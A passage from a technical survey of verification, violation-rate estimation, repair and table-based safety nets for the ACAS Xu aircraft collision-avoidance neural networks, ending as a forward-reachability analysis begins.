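The decision diagrams cannot test the remaining properties, 1 and 2, as written, because they record only the advisory that the table selects, not the size of COC's score (property 1) or whether COC ranks last (property 2). Boniol and colleagues do not explain what they checked instead. The two properties share an input region and have identical results, so the check may have been whether the table always selects COC there. If so, "fails" means only that the table selects a turn somewhere in the region, which violates neither property. "Holds" would imply that the table satisfies property 2, because an advisory with the best score cannot also have the worst, unless all five are tied.

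Differences in score scaling could affect the result for property 1, because its limit of 1,500 would represent a different value if the newer tables use different units. They cannot explain the results for the other nine properties, which depend only on the order of the scores.

The table has changed since the networks were trained, which could explain any of the results. A property may hold on the older table and fail on the newer ones, or the reverse.

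Some of the "holds" results may also mean very little, because a property holds automatically if its region contains no grid states. The tables have an angle value only about every 9° on average, and property 9 allows the intruder's heading a range of only 0.6°, so its region may contain few grid states or none. Boniol and colleagues do not report how many states each region contains. They also do not say whether they kept the exclusions for properties 3 and 4, so their results for COC may not contradict the networks' violations at 60 seconds and above.

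A proposed eleventh property requires COC for an intruder "approaching the ownship from behind at a lower speed". A slower aircraft on nearly the same heading would normally fall further behind, so the property unsurprisingly holds on all five tables. Unlike the original ten properties, though, it compares the two speeds directly.

When a property and a table really conflict, Boniol and colleagues ask which should count as correct. The table could be wrong, since it is optimal only for the encounter model and penalties engineers used to compute it. But the property is a simple rule that may not account for a good reason to turn. This matters when repairing a network, because forcing it to satisfy a property that its table violates would make it a worse copy of the table.

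### Which violations are network errors

Property 8 is the clearest case of a network error. The Reluplex paper reports that the counterexample contradicted the original lookup table and confirmed a discrepancy already found in simulations, which retraining would address. The property also holds on the standard's table for a previous weak-left advisory.

The violation of property 7 is probably a network error too. When the previous advisory is COC, the standard's table contains no strong turns at large vertical separation, but the network outputs them. This evidence is weaker because it comes only from the later table.

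Property 2 is harder to judge. The Reluplex team considered its violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A network that has ordered a turn may therefore keep ordering it even when the intruder is far away.

This bias only partly explains the violations. A bias towards continuing a left turn could put weak left ahead of COC, but a violation requires all four turns, including the right turns, to score at least as well as COC. In five of the violating networks, the previous advisory is COC, so the bias should favour COC.

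The violations of property 2 may also come from the training method. The asymmetric loss did little to preserve the ranking of advisories below the best one, and property 2 depends on which advisory ranks last. If the table already favours a turn, COC's exact rank matters only when the system combines scores from several states or intruders.

This explanation works less well when the previous advisory was weak left or weak right. If Boniol and colleagues did check whether the table always selects COC, then the standard's tables always rank COC first in this region after those two advisories. Yet 17 of the 18 networks for those advisories rank COC last somewhere in the region. Either the networks learned the region badly or the tables changed after the networks were trained.

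A counterexample may also lie between grid points, where the network had no training data. Rounding the counterexample's inputs to the original grid would show whether the violation also occurs at points the network was trained on. However, *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) notes that the original grid for ownship speed is not public. The paper calls the properties a "sanity check", which is fair because they can expose a suspicious advisory but don't show how much harm it would do.

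*DeepSafe* (2017) found similar faults by looking for small input changes that alter the advisory of one of the 45 networks. In one example, the advisory was strong left instead of strong right. According to the paper, ACAS Xu experts considered the examples borderline cases of little importance. Those examples concerned robustness, so the experts' view does not show whether the violations of properties 2, 7 and 8 matter.

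### How large the violating regions are

A verifier gives the same answer whether a network violates a property at one point or in half the input region. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting the violations instead. It defines the *violation rate* as the fraction of inputs in the region that violate the property, with every input rounded to a fixed number of decimals.

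Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether any input in the region violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If the region contains both kinds, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each part. It stops when the inputs in each part either all satisfy the property or all violate it, then adds up the violating parts. In a small example with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of 10,201 points violate the property, a rate of 87.7%.

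Exact counting takes many calls to the verifier and quickly becomes impractical. Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, making it one of the hardest counting problems of its kind. They therefore offer a randomised method that gives a lower bound on the rate, with a known probability of being correct.

How easily solvers find counterexamples roughly indicates how many inputs violate a property. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) examines one linear region of a network at a time. It found the violations of properties 3 and 4 in the first region it examined, but needed up to 10,000 regions to find most of the violations of property 2. SobolBox, the 2026 competitor that relies on sampling, still found 35 of the 39 violations of property 2 in under half a second each. It and six other solvers missed the violation of property 7, which suggests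 that few inputs violate that property.

### Bounds on the probability of a violation

*Probabilistic verification* computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn from a chosen distribution. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) starts with bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability that the property holds. It splits the input space into boxes and bounds the network's outputs in each. It adds a box's probability to the lower bound if every input in the box satisfies the property, and subtracts it from the upper bound if every input violates the property. It then splits the undecided boxes again, usually starting with the most probable.

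Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts by sampling inputs close to the boundary between good and bad outputs, then fitting a decision tree to the samples so that the boxes follow that boundary. They test the method on property 2 with nine of the networks and compare it with ProbStar, an earlier tool based on star sets.

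The table below combines the two tools' results, converted to the probability of a violation. The lower bounds are ProbStar's, which were at least as tight as the new method's on every network, and the upper bounds are from the new method.

| Previous advisory | τ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 40 s | 0.28% | 1.53% |
| Weak left | 1 s | 1.96% | 7.59% |
| Weak left | 100 s | 0.03% | 4.60% |
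| Weak right | 0 s | 3.05% | 7.67% |
| Weak right | 40 s | 2.08% | 8.50% |
| Weak right | 60 s | 0.23% | 7.64% |
| Strong left | 0 s | 0.10% | 3.83% |
| Strong left | 60 s | 2.08% | 8.66% |
| Strong right | 5 s | 0.00% | 2.66% |

The violations are therefore a minority of cases on all nine networks, but they make up at least about 2% on four of them. On the last network, the lower bound is zero to the precision reported. Solvers in the competition found a valid counterexample for that network, so a violation exists, but SobolBox missed it.

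With parallel computing, the new method took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes per network. A basic branch-and-bound method did not finish on any of the nine within two hours. It always cut the longest side of a box, whereas the 2024 paper recommends choosing the side by how much the cut is likely to improve the bounds. The comparison may therefore understate what the earlier method can do.

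Li and colleagues also describe an output as unsafe under property 2 when COC has the best score, whereas the original property forbids COC from having the worst score. Under their description, the first row would mean that a network used when no turn is under way almost never advises COC for a distant, slow intruder. That is implausible, so the bounds probably refer to the original property.

### What the probability depends on

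These percentages depend on the assumed input distribution as well as on the network. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and the property fails only between 0.9 and 1. If all values are equally likely, the probability of a violation is 10%. If the input instead follows a Gaussian distribution, the probability is about 0.3% with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and about 34% with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

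Li and colleagues model input noise with Gaussian distributions, so their probability is best understood as the chance that noisy readings around a given state lead to a violation. Marzari and colleagues' violation rate weights every input in the region equally. Neither measures how often a violation would occur in real traffic.

Encounters in which a network violates property 2 would probably be very rare. The property applies only when the ownship flies at 1,145 ft/s or more, which is slightly above the speed of sound at sea level, and the intruder flies more slowly than most aeroplanes can. The region it covers is also small. If 5% of that region violated the property, the violations would occupy one part in 100,000 of a network's input space.

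A statistical model of actual encounters, like those used in simulations of the compressed tables, would give a more useful figure. The 2024 method could in principle use such a model, since it can handle several kinds of complex distribution, including Bayesian networks. The result would still be a rate of questionable advisories, not of near mid-air collisions.

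## Repairing networks that violate a property

A counterexample shows that a network violates a property, but not how to correct it. Repair methods change the network until the property holds, while trying to preserve the rest of its behaviour. Preserving that behaviour matters as much as satisfying the property, because a network that always advised COC would satisfy properties 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10 but would never prevent a collision.

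*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) defines repair as bringing the rate of violations below a chosen threshold while reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs by no more than a chosen tolerance. For ACAS Xu, the threshold is usually zero. Without the original lookup table, repair studies measure accuracy as agreement with the network before repair.

### The smallest change to one layer

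In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020), Goldberger, Adi and colleagues start with a few inputs for which the network gives the wrong advisory, and the correct advisory for each. They then look for the smallest change to the weights of one layer that makes the network give the correct advisory for all of these inputs.

Verifiers normally search over a network's inputs, but Goldberger and colleagues use one to search over changes to the weights of a chosen layer. For a given input, the values that reach this layer are fixed, so the weight changes can serve as the inputs to a new network made of this layer and the ones after it. The verifier then searches for changes no larger than δ that produce the correct advisory. Repeating the search with different values of δ finds the smallest change that works.

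Each extra faulty input adds another copy of the later layers, which soon makes the search slow. The output layer is much easier to change because no ReLUs follow it. If the size of a repair is its largest single weight change, the problem becomes a *linear program*, in which a linear quantity is minimised subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves linear programs quickly.

Correcting the network's output on a few inputs does not ensure that the property holds, so the method runs in a loop. The verifier checks the modified network, and if it finds another counterexample, the program adds it to the list and modifies the original network again. Goldberger and colleagues tried this on the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 100 seconds, which violates property 8. The first two rounds each changed a single weight in the output layer, and the third changed two,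 all by about 0.003 or less. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still verifying the third version. The counterexamples lay far apart, so the violations were not confined to one small region of the input space.

Small weight changes can also have large effects. In another experiment, the same researchers modified a network that reads handwritten digits to change the label it gave to one image at a time. The smallest total weight change that achieved this reduced accuracy from 97% to 94% on average, but to 56% in the worst case. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the approach to changes in several layers.

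### A repair by linear programming

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use linear programming for any layer, and for whole regions of inputs as well as single points. A simplified version of their example has one input and two ReLUs:

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The output y is −x when x is between 0 and 1, and −1 when x is above 1. Suppose y must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1.5. The network violates this property for every x in that range above 0.8.

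Repairing a ReLU network is difficult because its weights determine both which ReLUs are active and what the network outputs. For example, changing ReLU(x − 1) to ReLU(2x − 1) makes the output steeper, but also moves the point where the ReLU becomes active from x = 1 to x = 0.5. The output therefore doesn't vary linearly with the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem by keeping two copies of the weights. The first copy stays fixed and only determines which ReLUs are active. The second copy computes the output, and the repair changes only that copy.

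Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the weights on x in the first and second ReLUs, and *c* the change to the second ReLU's constant. With the switching points fixed, the network consists of straight pieces. Each piece stays within the limits if both its ends do, so checking four values is enough to cover the whole range.

| Point | Original output | Output after the change | With a = −0.2, b = c = 0 |
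|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5a | −0.4 |
| x = 1, end of the first piece | −1 | −1 − a | −0.8 |
| x = 1, start of the second piece | −1 | −1 − a + b + c | −0.8 |
| x = 1.5 | −1 | −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c | −0.7 |

The point x = 1 appears twice because a repair could introduce a jump there. The first row requires *a* to be at least −0.2 and the second requires it to be at most −0.2, so *a* must be −0.2. The other two changes can stay at zero. If no values had met all the conditions, the linear program would have proved that this layer could not be repaired in this way.

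This is the smallest possible repair of that layer, but it changes the network's output on inputs that the property doesn't cover. At x = 2, the output rises from −1 to −0.6.

For ACAS Xu, the method needs the corners of every linear piece in the property's region. The available algorithm could find these only on two-dimensional slices, so Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random slices through the five-dimensional region of property 8. They used the same network as Goldberger and colleagues. Property 8 allows either COC or weak left, but a linear program cannot express "or", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the network already ranked higher.

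The program repaired all ten slices in 21 seconds by changing the output layer, and proved that changing any other single layer could not meet the same conditions. Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested 5,466 known counterexamples outside the slices. The repair corrected 5,176 of them, but the other 290 remain, so the new network still violates property 8. In a second set of 5,466 points, where the original network had given the correct advisory, the repaired network kept it at every point. Ordinary retraining on points sampled from the slices made the advisory wrong at 650 of those points.

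### Patches for single linear regions

REASSURE, the method in Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), adds a small patch network for each linear region that contains a fault. It avoids side effects by leaving the original weights unchanged.

For each of these regions, a linear program finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the outputs acceptable. A second function, g(x), equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 in a narrow band around it. The patch adds the following to the network's output:

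ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K)

where K is at least as large as p ever gets, in either direction. Inside the region, g is 1 and the expression reduces to p. Beyond the band, g is 0, both ReLUs return zero and the original output stands.

In the small network above, the flat piece beyond x = 1 needs a correction of 0.2, which raises its output from −1 to −0.8. The output at x = 0.5 stays at −0.5, whereas the linear-programming repair moved it to −0.4. The violation between x = 0.8 and x = 1 is on the sloping piece and needs a separate patch.

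The number of patches grows with the number of faulty regions. Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a HorizontalCAS network with 87 faulty regions. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, two more than HorizontalCAS networks, so a violation spread over a large region of their input space could require far more patches.

### Retraining until the verifier finds nothing

Retraining is less precise but can handle whole properties. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) turns each property into a number that is negative exactly when the network violates it. For property 2, this number is the highest score among the four turns minus the score of COC. If COC scores 12 and the highest turn scores 10, the number is −2, so the network violates the property.

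A general-purpose optimiser searches the property's region for inputs that make this number negative. SpecRepair then resumes training with an extra penalty for each counterexample, equal to the size of the violation times a weight μ. It keeps the ordinary training loss to preserve accuracy, using random samples of the original network's scores in place of the missing data. When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the result, because the search is fast but can miss violations. If the check fails, SpecRepair returns to training. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report that SpecRepair produced more safe networks than comparable methods, and in less time.

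*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong et al., 2020) introduces *nRepair*. This method also collects counterexamples with a verifier, but it sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network and all other inputs to the original.

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, repair a network using the complete set of counterexamples instead of individual ones. Their program computes every part of the input region that leads to a forbidden output and takes the corners of each part. For each corner, it finds the nearest acceptable output and trains the network towards it. It then recomputes these parts and repeats until none remain. The method can run without training data. A "minimal" version adds a loss on 10,000 samples from the original network to limit other changes.

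An earlier program, ART, also retrains on regions, but its loose enclosures of the outputs include some that no input produces, so it can correct faults that do not exist. On one network that already satisfied properties 3 and 4, ART shifted the whole range of outputs for those properties, while Yang and colleagues' method hardly moved it.

### Results on the 45 networks

Yang and colleagues tried to repair all 35 networks that violate a property they should satisfy. Of these, 34 violate property 2 after a turn advisory, and the other violates property 7. One of the 34 also violates property 8. The table compares the results from Yang and colleagues, and those for ART, with the two repair attempts that addressed only property 8.

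| Method | Target | Outcome | Time | Agreement with the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | property 8, one network | three counterexamples corrected, property not proved | stopped after several days | not reported |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | ten slices of property 8, one network | slices proved, other violations remain | 21 s | no loss at 5,466 points |
| ART | 35 networks | 33 repaired | 71 s on average | 94.87% on average, 88.74% at worst |
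| ART with tighter enclosures | 35 networks | 35 repaired | 89 s on average | 96.23% on average, 90.38% at worst |
| Yang and colleagues, no data | 35 networks | 35 repaired | 66 s on average | 99.74% on average, 98.66% at worst |
| Yang and colleagues, minimal | 35 networks | 35 repaired | not given separately | 99.83% on average, 99.38% at worst |

The average times exclude the two networks that violate properties 7 and 8, whose input regions are much larger. ART took just over a minute for each. Yang and colleagues' exact method took two hours for the property 7 network and one hour for the property 8 network.

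The difference between the last two rows means little, because Yang and colleagues ran the minimal version with six settings per network and reported the best result. The difference between exact regions and loose enclosures is more convincing. Early in a repair with ART, agreement with some of the original networks fell below 20%, then recovered.

### What a repaired network does differently

Repairing a violation of property 2 need not change any advisory. Suppose that for a distant, slow intruder, the scores are 12 for COC, 5 for weak left, 6 for weak right, 7 for strong left and 10 for strong right. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, which is weak left, but the output violates property 2 because COC has the highest score. The nearest acceptable output moves COC just below 11 and strong right just above it. This output satisfies the property, and the advisory is still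 weak left.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. On the network they examined in detail, strong right usually had the second-highest score when property 2 failed, and the repair changed that score the most. A repaired network can still advise the unnecessary turn that makes such a violation worrying. Since 34 of the 35 networks violate property 2, a perfect success rate is weak evidence that the networks now give better advice.

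The agreement figures also show hardly anything about a repair's effects near the repaired region, though they can show that it did no widespread damage. Yang and colleagues measured them on 5,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. Property 2 covers about one part in 5,000 of that space, so on average only one test input fell in the region being repaired. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* compares networks on a grid of more than 24 million points, which is a much better check.

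Even perfect agreement would only show that the repaired network had preserved the original's behavior, including its errors. A repair probably brings the network closer to its table for property 8, whose known counterexample contradicts the original table, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does for property 2. The developers could avoid this uncertainty by retraining on the table, with extra weight on the states the network gets wrong.

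A reduction in collisions would be the most useful result, but none of the experiments in the table measured it. High agreement is not a substitute for measuring collisions, because the first set of 45 small networks also seemed to match its lookup table well but did worse in simulation. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) judges repairs by whether the whole controlled system is safe again after new obstacles appear in its path. However, its four test problems, which include a pendulum and a car on a hill, are much simpler than an encounter between two aircraft.

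## Guarding the network with the table, or encoding the table exactly

A repaired network can still disagree with the lookup table on inputs nobody checked. A *safety net* leaves the network unchanged and overrides it wherever its agreement with the table has not been proved. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed a safety net for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They doubted that the ten properties could ever be enough for certification, and used the table as the specification.

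### Proving agreement box by box

The grid values of the table divide the space of encounters into boxes. A box in three variables has eight corners, and the table has an advisory for each corner. The construction goes as follows:

1. List the advisories that the table gives at the corners of a box.
2. Use a verifier to check whether the network can output any other advisory anywhere in the box.
3. If the verifier cannot rule this out, store the box together with the table's entries for it.
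4. In flight, look for the current state among the stored boxes first. If it is in one of them, use the table's entry. Otherwise, run the network.

Suppose a box covers distances from 7,000 to 9,000 ft and a 9° range of each angle. If the table gives weak left at all eight corners, the network must give weak left at every point inside. If six corners have weak left and two have COC, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box.

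Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier that is sound but not complete. It took about 15 minutes for each set of networks and worked well where one advisory scored far better than the rest. They then ran two complete solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided, which took 48 to 63 hours. Most of these boxes were in areas where the table's advisory is a turn.

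The table gives the same advisory at every corner in 87% of the boxes. In the other 13%, the network could, for example, give COC at a corner where the table gives weak left, and the box would still pass if the table gives COC at another corner. This probably explains why the networks disagree with the table at nearly 5% of grid points but fail in a much smaller share of boxes. It also means the combined system does not always give the table's exact advisory, although Damour and colleagues describe its outputs as exactly the same.

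### A small slice of the table

The proof covers 304,000 boxes, all with τ = 0, an ownship speed of 438 ft/s and an intruder speed of 414 ft/s. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case because the table's advisories are similar for slower aircraft. Their argument is a reason to start with these speeds, but the proof does not extend to others, and the original 45 networks accept speeds of up to 1,200 ft/s.

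Covering all speeds at τ = 0 would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the pace of the 2021 experiments, the complete solvers would need eight months or more for each set of networks. Current solvers are much faster, and a computer can check many boxes in parallel, so time is no longer the main obstacle.

### How much memory the first safety net needs

Published figures for the size of this system differ widely. Damour and colleagues put the original 45 networks at 150 MB, and Christensen and colleagues quote 122 MB and 218 MB for the two new designs. These figures are inconsistent with the layer sizes in the original paper. One new design has the same hidden layers as the released networks, so 45 of them also need 2.4 MB. The other has hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 nodes, so each network has 11,717 parameters and the full set needs 2.1 MB. Slides by team member Pagetti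 (2023), in *CertifAI chair*, give 3 MB for the networks, which is close to the size calculated from the parameter count.

The safety net adds little to this. At the original paper's 24 bytes per stored box, which is enough for the six bounds but not for the table's entries, the boxes take up 974 kB for the networks from *Reluplex* and about 4 kB for each of the new designs. The difference may arise because the older networks were trained on an earlier table. Christensen and colleagues report 162 kB and 39 kB for the new designs, but on any of these figures the networks and box bounds together take up less than 3.5 MB.

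A safety net for the whole table would be much larger. Boniol and colleagues cite a 2023 thesis by Arthur Clavière, another member of the team, which puts the total at about 65 MB with one of the table's variables held fixed. Most of that memory holds the stored exceptions, so the size of the networks hardly affects the total.

### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues build their safety nets without a verifier. They run the network at every grid point, compare its advisory with the table's, and store the points where the two differ. This works because the grid is finite. Unlike the box method, it also gives exact agreement at every grid point.

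They applied the method to the open-source systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, after trying networks of different depths, widths and activation functions. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best, and ReLU did at least as well as two newer alternatives. Training took 77 hours for HorizontalCAS and 269 for VerticalCAS.

| System | Networks | Grid points | Network correct | Size of networks | Size of stored exceptions | Total |
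|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On an ordinary processor, an advisory takes about 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS.

The paper compares these totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS Xu tables need and reports a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS, although HorizontalCAS is a far smaller system than ACAS Xu. A plain list of HorizontalCAS advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VerticalCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB.

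Part of the problem is that the program uses about 280 bytes to store each VerticalCAS exception, when Christensen and colleagues calculate that 17 would be enough. They estimate that using 17 bytes would shrink the VerticalCAS system to 20 MiB, but a list with four bits per advisory would still be slightly smaller, at about 17 MiB. On these two systems, then, combining a network with exceptions has no clear advantage over listing the answers.

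The result could differ for the full ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues put its state space at about four orders of magnitude larger than that of a single HorizontalCAS network, and they warn against using their figures to estimate the size of the full ACAS Xu.

### What happens between grid points

An aircraft's state almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so Christensen and colleagues' system rounds it to the nearest one before choosing an advisory. They say the original table-based systems instead *interpolate*, computing a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding grid points.

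The two methods can give different advisories. This example uses invented scores for two advisories at neighbouring distances in the HorizontalCAS grid, 9,000 and 11,000 ft, with everything else fixed. Higher scores are better.

| Distance | COC | Weak left | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ft, from the table | −8 | −2 | weak left |
| 11,000 ft, from the table | −1 | −3 | COC |
| 10,200 ft, interpolated | −3.8 | −2.6 | weak left |
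| 10,200 ft, rounded to 11,000 ft | −1 | −3 | COC |

As the aircraft approach each other, the advisory switches to weak left at 10,500 ft with interpolation and at 10,000 ft with rounding. Two HorizontalCAS aircraft flying head-on close at 400 ft/s, so rounding delays the turn by just over a second. Rounding the angles can have a larger effect. The grid's angles are 9° apart, so at 10,000 ft rounding can shift the intruder's assumed position by almost 800 ft, more than the 500 ft limit for an NMAC.

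Sources disagree about whether ACAS Xu itself interpolates between grid points or looks up the nearest one. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* also calls for interpolation and warns that the wrong scheme can lead to collisions. Boniol and colleagues, who worked with the standardised tables, describe a nearest-point lookup, as in the 2016 simulations. If they are right, rounding to the nearest grid point adds no error beyond what the table-based system already has.

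The box method covers the states between grid points, but interpolation complicates it too. Suppose three advisories score 0, −10 and −3 at one grid point and −10, 0 and −3 at the next. Halfway between, the averages are −5, −5 and −3, so the third advisory has the highest score although it is best at neither grid point. The box rule would count it as an error.

### An exact decision diagram

Boniol and colleagues use *binary decision diagrams*, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests, instead of neural networks. The diagrams with which they checked the ten properties can also choose advisories in flight. A diagram stays small because it stores any part common to several paths only once.

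Boniol and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function "(x and y) or (y and z)". For example, y could mean "the intruder is near", x "it is ahead" and z "it is closing", with the function deciding whether to turn. A full decision tree would need seven tests to cover the eight combinations, but a diagram that starts with y needs only three. If the intruder is not near, there is no turn. If it is near, the diagram tests x, and it tests z only if the intruder is not ahead. Starting with x and then testing y would take four tests, because the consequences of y would then depend on x.

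To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues number the grid values of each variable and write the numbers in a *Gray code*, a binary code in which consecutive numbers differ in a single bit. The two speeds and τ need four bits each, and the distance and the two angles need six each, for a total of 30. In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100, so all three bits flip. In a Gray code it changes 010 to 110. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, and giving them similar codes makes them easier to merge in the diagram.

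The order of the tests affects the diagram's size as much as it does in the small example. For the table with a previous advisory of strong right, an automatic search for a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

Each state in the table belongs to exactly one advisory's set, so the program can leave out the largest set and infer its advisory when a state is in none of the other four. The final code is about 1.5 million lines of C. Boniol and colleagues checked it against every entry in the tables and found no differences.

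### Size and speed of the diagrams

The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table. Much of that difference arises because the diagrams leave out the scores. Boniol and colleagues suggest that about 94 MB per table would be a fairer comparison, and the diagrams are still 34 to 52 times smaller than that. Together they take up 11.9 MB, about a tenth of the network developers' 120 MB target.

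Boniol and colleagues timed the neural networks and the diagram for strong right on ten million random states. They timed the original table only on the desktop computer because it was too large for the embedded boards. The results table gives average times in microseconds, with the longest single run in brackets.

| Computer | Lookup table | Neural network | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 123 (7,964) | 1.6 (3,010) | 0.5 (2,640) |
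| BeagleBone Green | – | 514 (16,358) | 7.4 (5,786) |
| BeagleBone X15 | – | 72 (5,267) | 2.9 (1,064) |
| RISC-V board | – | 279 (4,574) | 5.4 (404) |
| Kria KR260 | – | 199 (1,400) | 3.1 (188) |

The diagram was faster on average on every machine, by a factor of 25 to 70 on the embedded boards. The shortest network run on the desktop was recorded as 9 nanoseconds, far too little time for the 13,000 multiplications a network requires, so that measurement was probably wrong and the other network timings may also be unreliable.

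Speed is also unlikely to determine the choice between the network and the diagram. ACAS Xu may need hundreds of evaluations a second, but at the average speed on the slowest board, 300 network evaluations would take about 0.15 seconds, within the one-second cycle. The diagram's advantage is greater for engineers who must guarantee a worst-case time. On a programmable chip, the diagram never took longer than 2.2 microseconds, though it used more than 70% of the chip's memory.

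### Why the missing scores matter

A decision diagram returns the best advisory for one intruder. With two intruders, the best advisory overall may not be the best for either one, as in the following invented example, where lower costs are better.

| Advisory | Cost for intruder A | Cost for intruder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Weak left | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Weak right | 8 | 1 | 9 |
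| Strong left | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Strong right | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The diagrams would return weak left for A and weak right for B, but would not show that strong left is a good answer to both. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their encoding supports only encounters with a single intruder. It may not fully support even those, because ACAS Xu also averages scores over several likely states.

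Adding the scores would take about 15 more bits, and Boniol and colleagues expect this to make the diagrams much larger. The diagrams are small now because large regions share one advisory, but scores can change from one grid point to the next. They suggest handling regions with an obvious advisory separately and using the space saved for the scores, but they have not tested this.

Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same limitation. They trained their networks to output only the best advisory, because this left far fewer exceptions to store than training on the scores. Damour and colleagues found the opposite and kept the scores, but their proofs cover only which advisory ranks first for one intruder, so they do not extend to a decision that combines two sets of scores.

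### Whether the network is still needed

| Method | Part covered | Size | What it guarantees | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety net with boxes (Damour and colleagues) | ACAS Xu at τ = 0 and one pair of speeds | under 3.5 MB | every state gets an advisory found at a corner of its box | other speeds and values of τ; exact agreement where corners differ; scores |
| Safety net with grid points (Christensen and colleagues) | HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS | 4.76 and 222.83 MiB | the table's advisory at every grid point | states between grid points; scores |
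| Decision diagrams (Boniol and colleagues) | all five horizontal ACAS Xu tables | 11.9 MB | the table's advisory at every grid point | states between grid points, if the system interpolates; scores |

All three methods also take the table as correct, so any collision that the table fails to prevent remains possible.

For a single intruder whose position is known accurately, the decision diagrams make a network unnecessary. They cover the full range of speeds and τ, fit on small computers and need no proof about a network. They also contain the right advisory for every grid point, so they would be a complete safety net.

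The safety-net research is still useful as practice for certifying other learned systems. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because a known correct answer exists for every input. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) applies a broader certification argument to the same case. But a network that recognises runways in camera images has no table of correct answers, so neither the stored exceptions nor the diagrams would work for it.

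The best remaining argument for using a network in ACAS Xu is that it can approximate all five scores in very little memory. Origami compression also keeps the scores but needs far more memory than the 45 networks. To make a network safe with several intruders, engineers would need to bound its error in every score, not just prove that it ranks the right advisory first. None of the three studies tries to bound these errors.

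## Forward reachability with aircraft dynamics

A closed-loop proof must account for how the aircraft move from one advisory to the next. Several groups have attempted such a proof using *forward reachability*, which computes all the states that could follow from a given set of encounters.

### One second of flight

In the usual model, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship immediately turns at the advised rate (0, 1.5 or 3° per second).

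Put the ownship at the origin, flying along the x axis, with the y axis pointing to its left. The intruder is then at x = ρ cos θ, y = ρ sin θ. If the ownship turns left at u radians per second, its position relative to the intruder changes in one second as follows:

- dx = x + v_int cos ψ − v_own sin(u)/u
- dy = y + v_int sin ψ − v_own (1 − cos u)/u

If u is zero, the last terms become v_own and 0. The ownship's nose now points in a new direction, so the axes have to turn with it:

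- x′ = dx cos u + dy sin u
- y′ = dy cos u − dx sin u
- ψ′ = ψ − u

τ falls by one each second until it reaches zero, and the advisory just issued becomes the previous advisory for the next step.

In the head-on encounter from the first section, both aircraft are at the same altitude, 12,000 ft apart and flying at 600 ft/s. Suppose the networks advise a weak left and then two strong lefts.

| Time | Network used (previous advisory) | New advisory | ρ | θ | ψ |
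|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | COC | weak left | 12,000 ft | 0° | 180° |
| 1 s | weak left | strong left | 10,800 ft | −1.5° | 178.5° |
| 2 s | strong left | strong left | 9,601 ft | −4.7° | 175.5° |
| 3 s | strong left | – | 8,405 ft | −8.2° | 172.5° |

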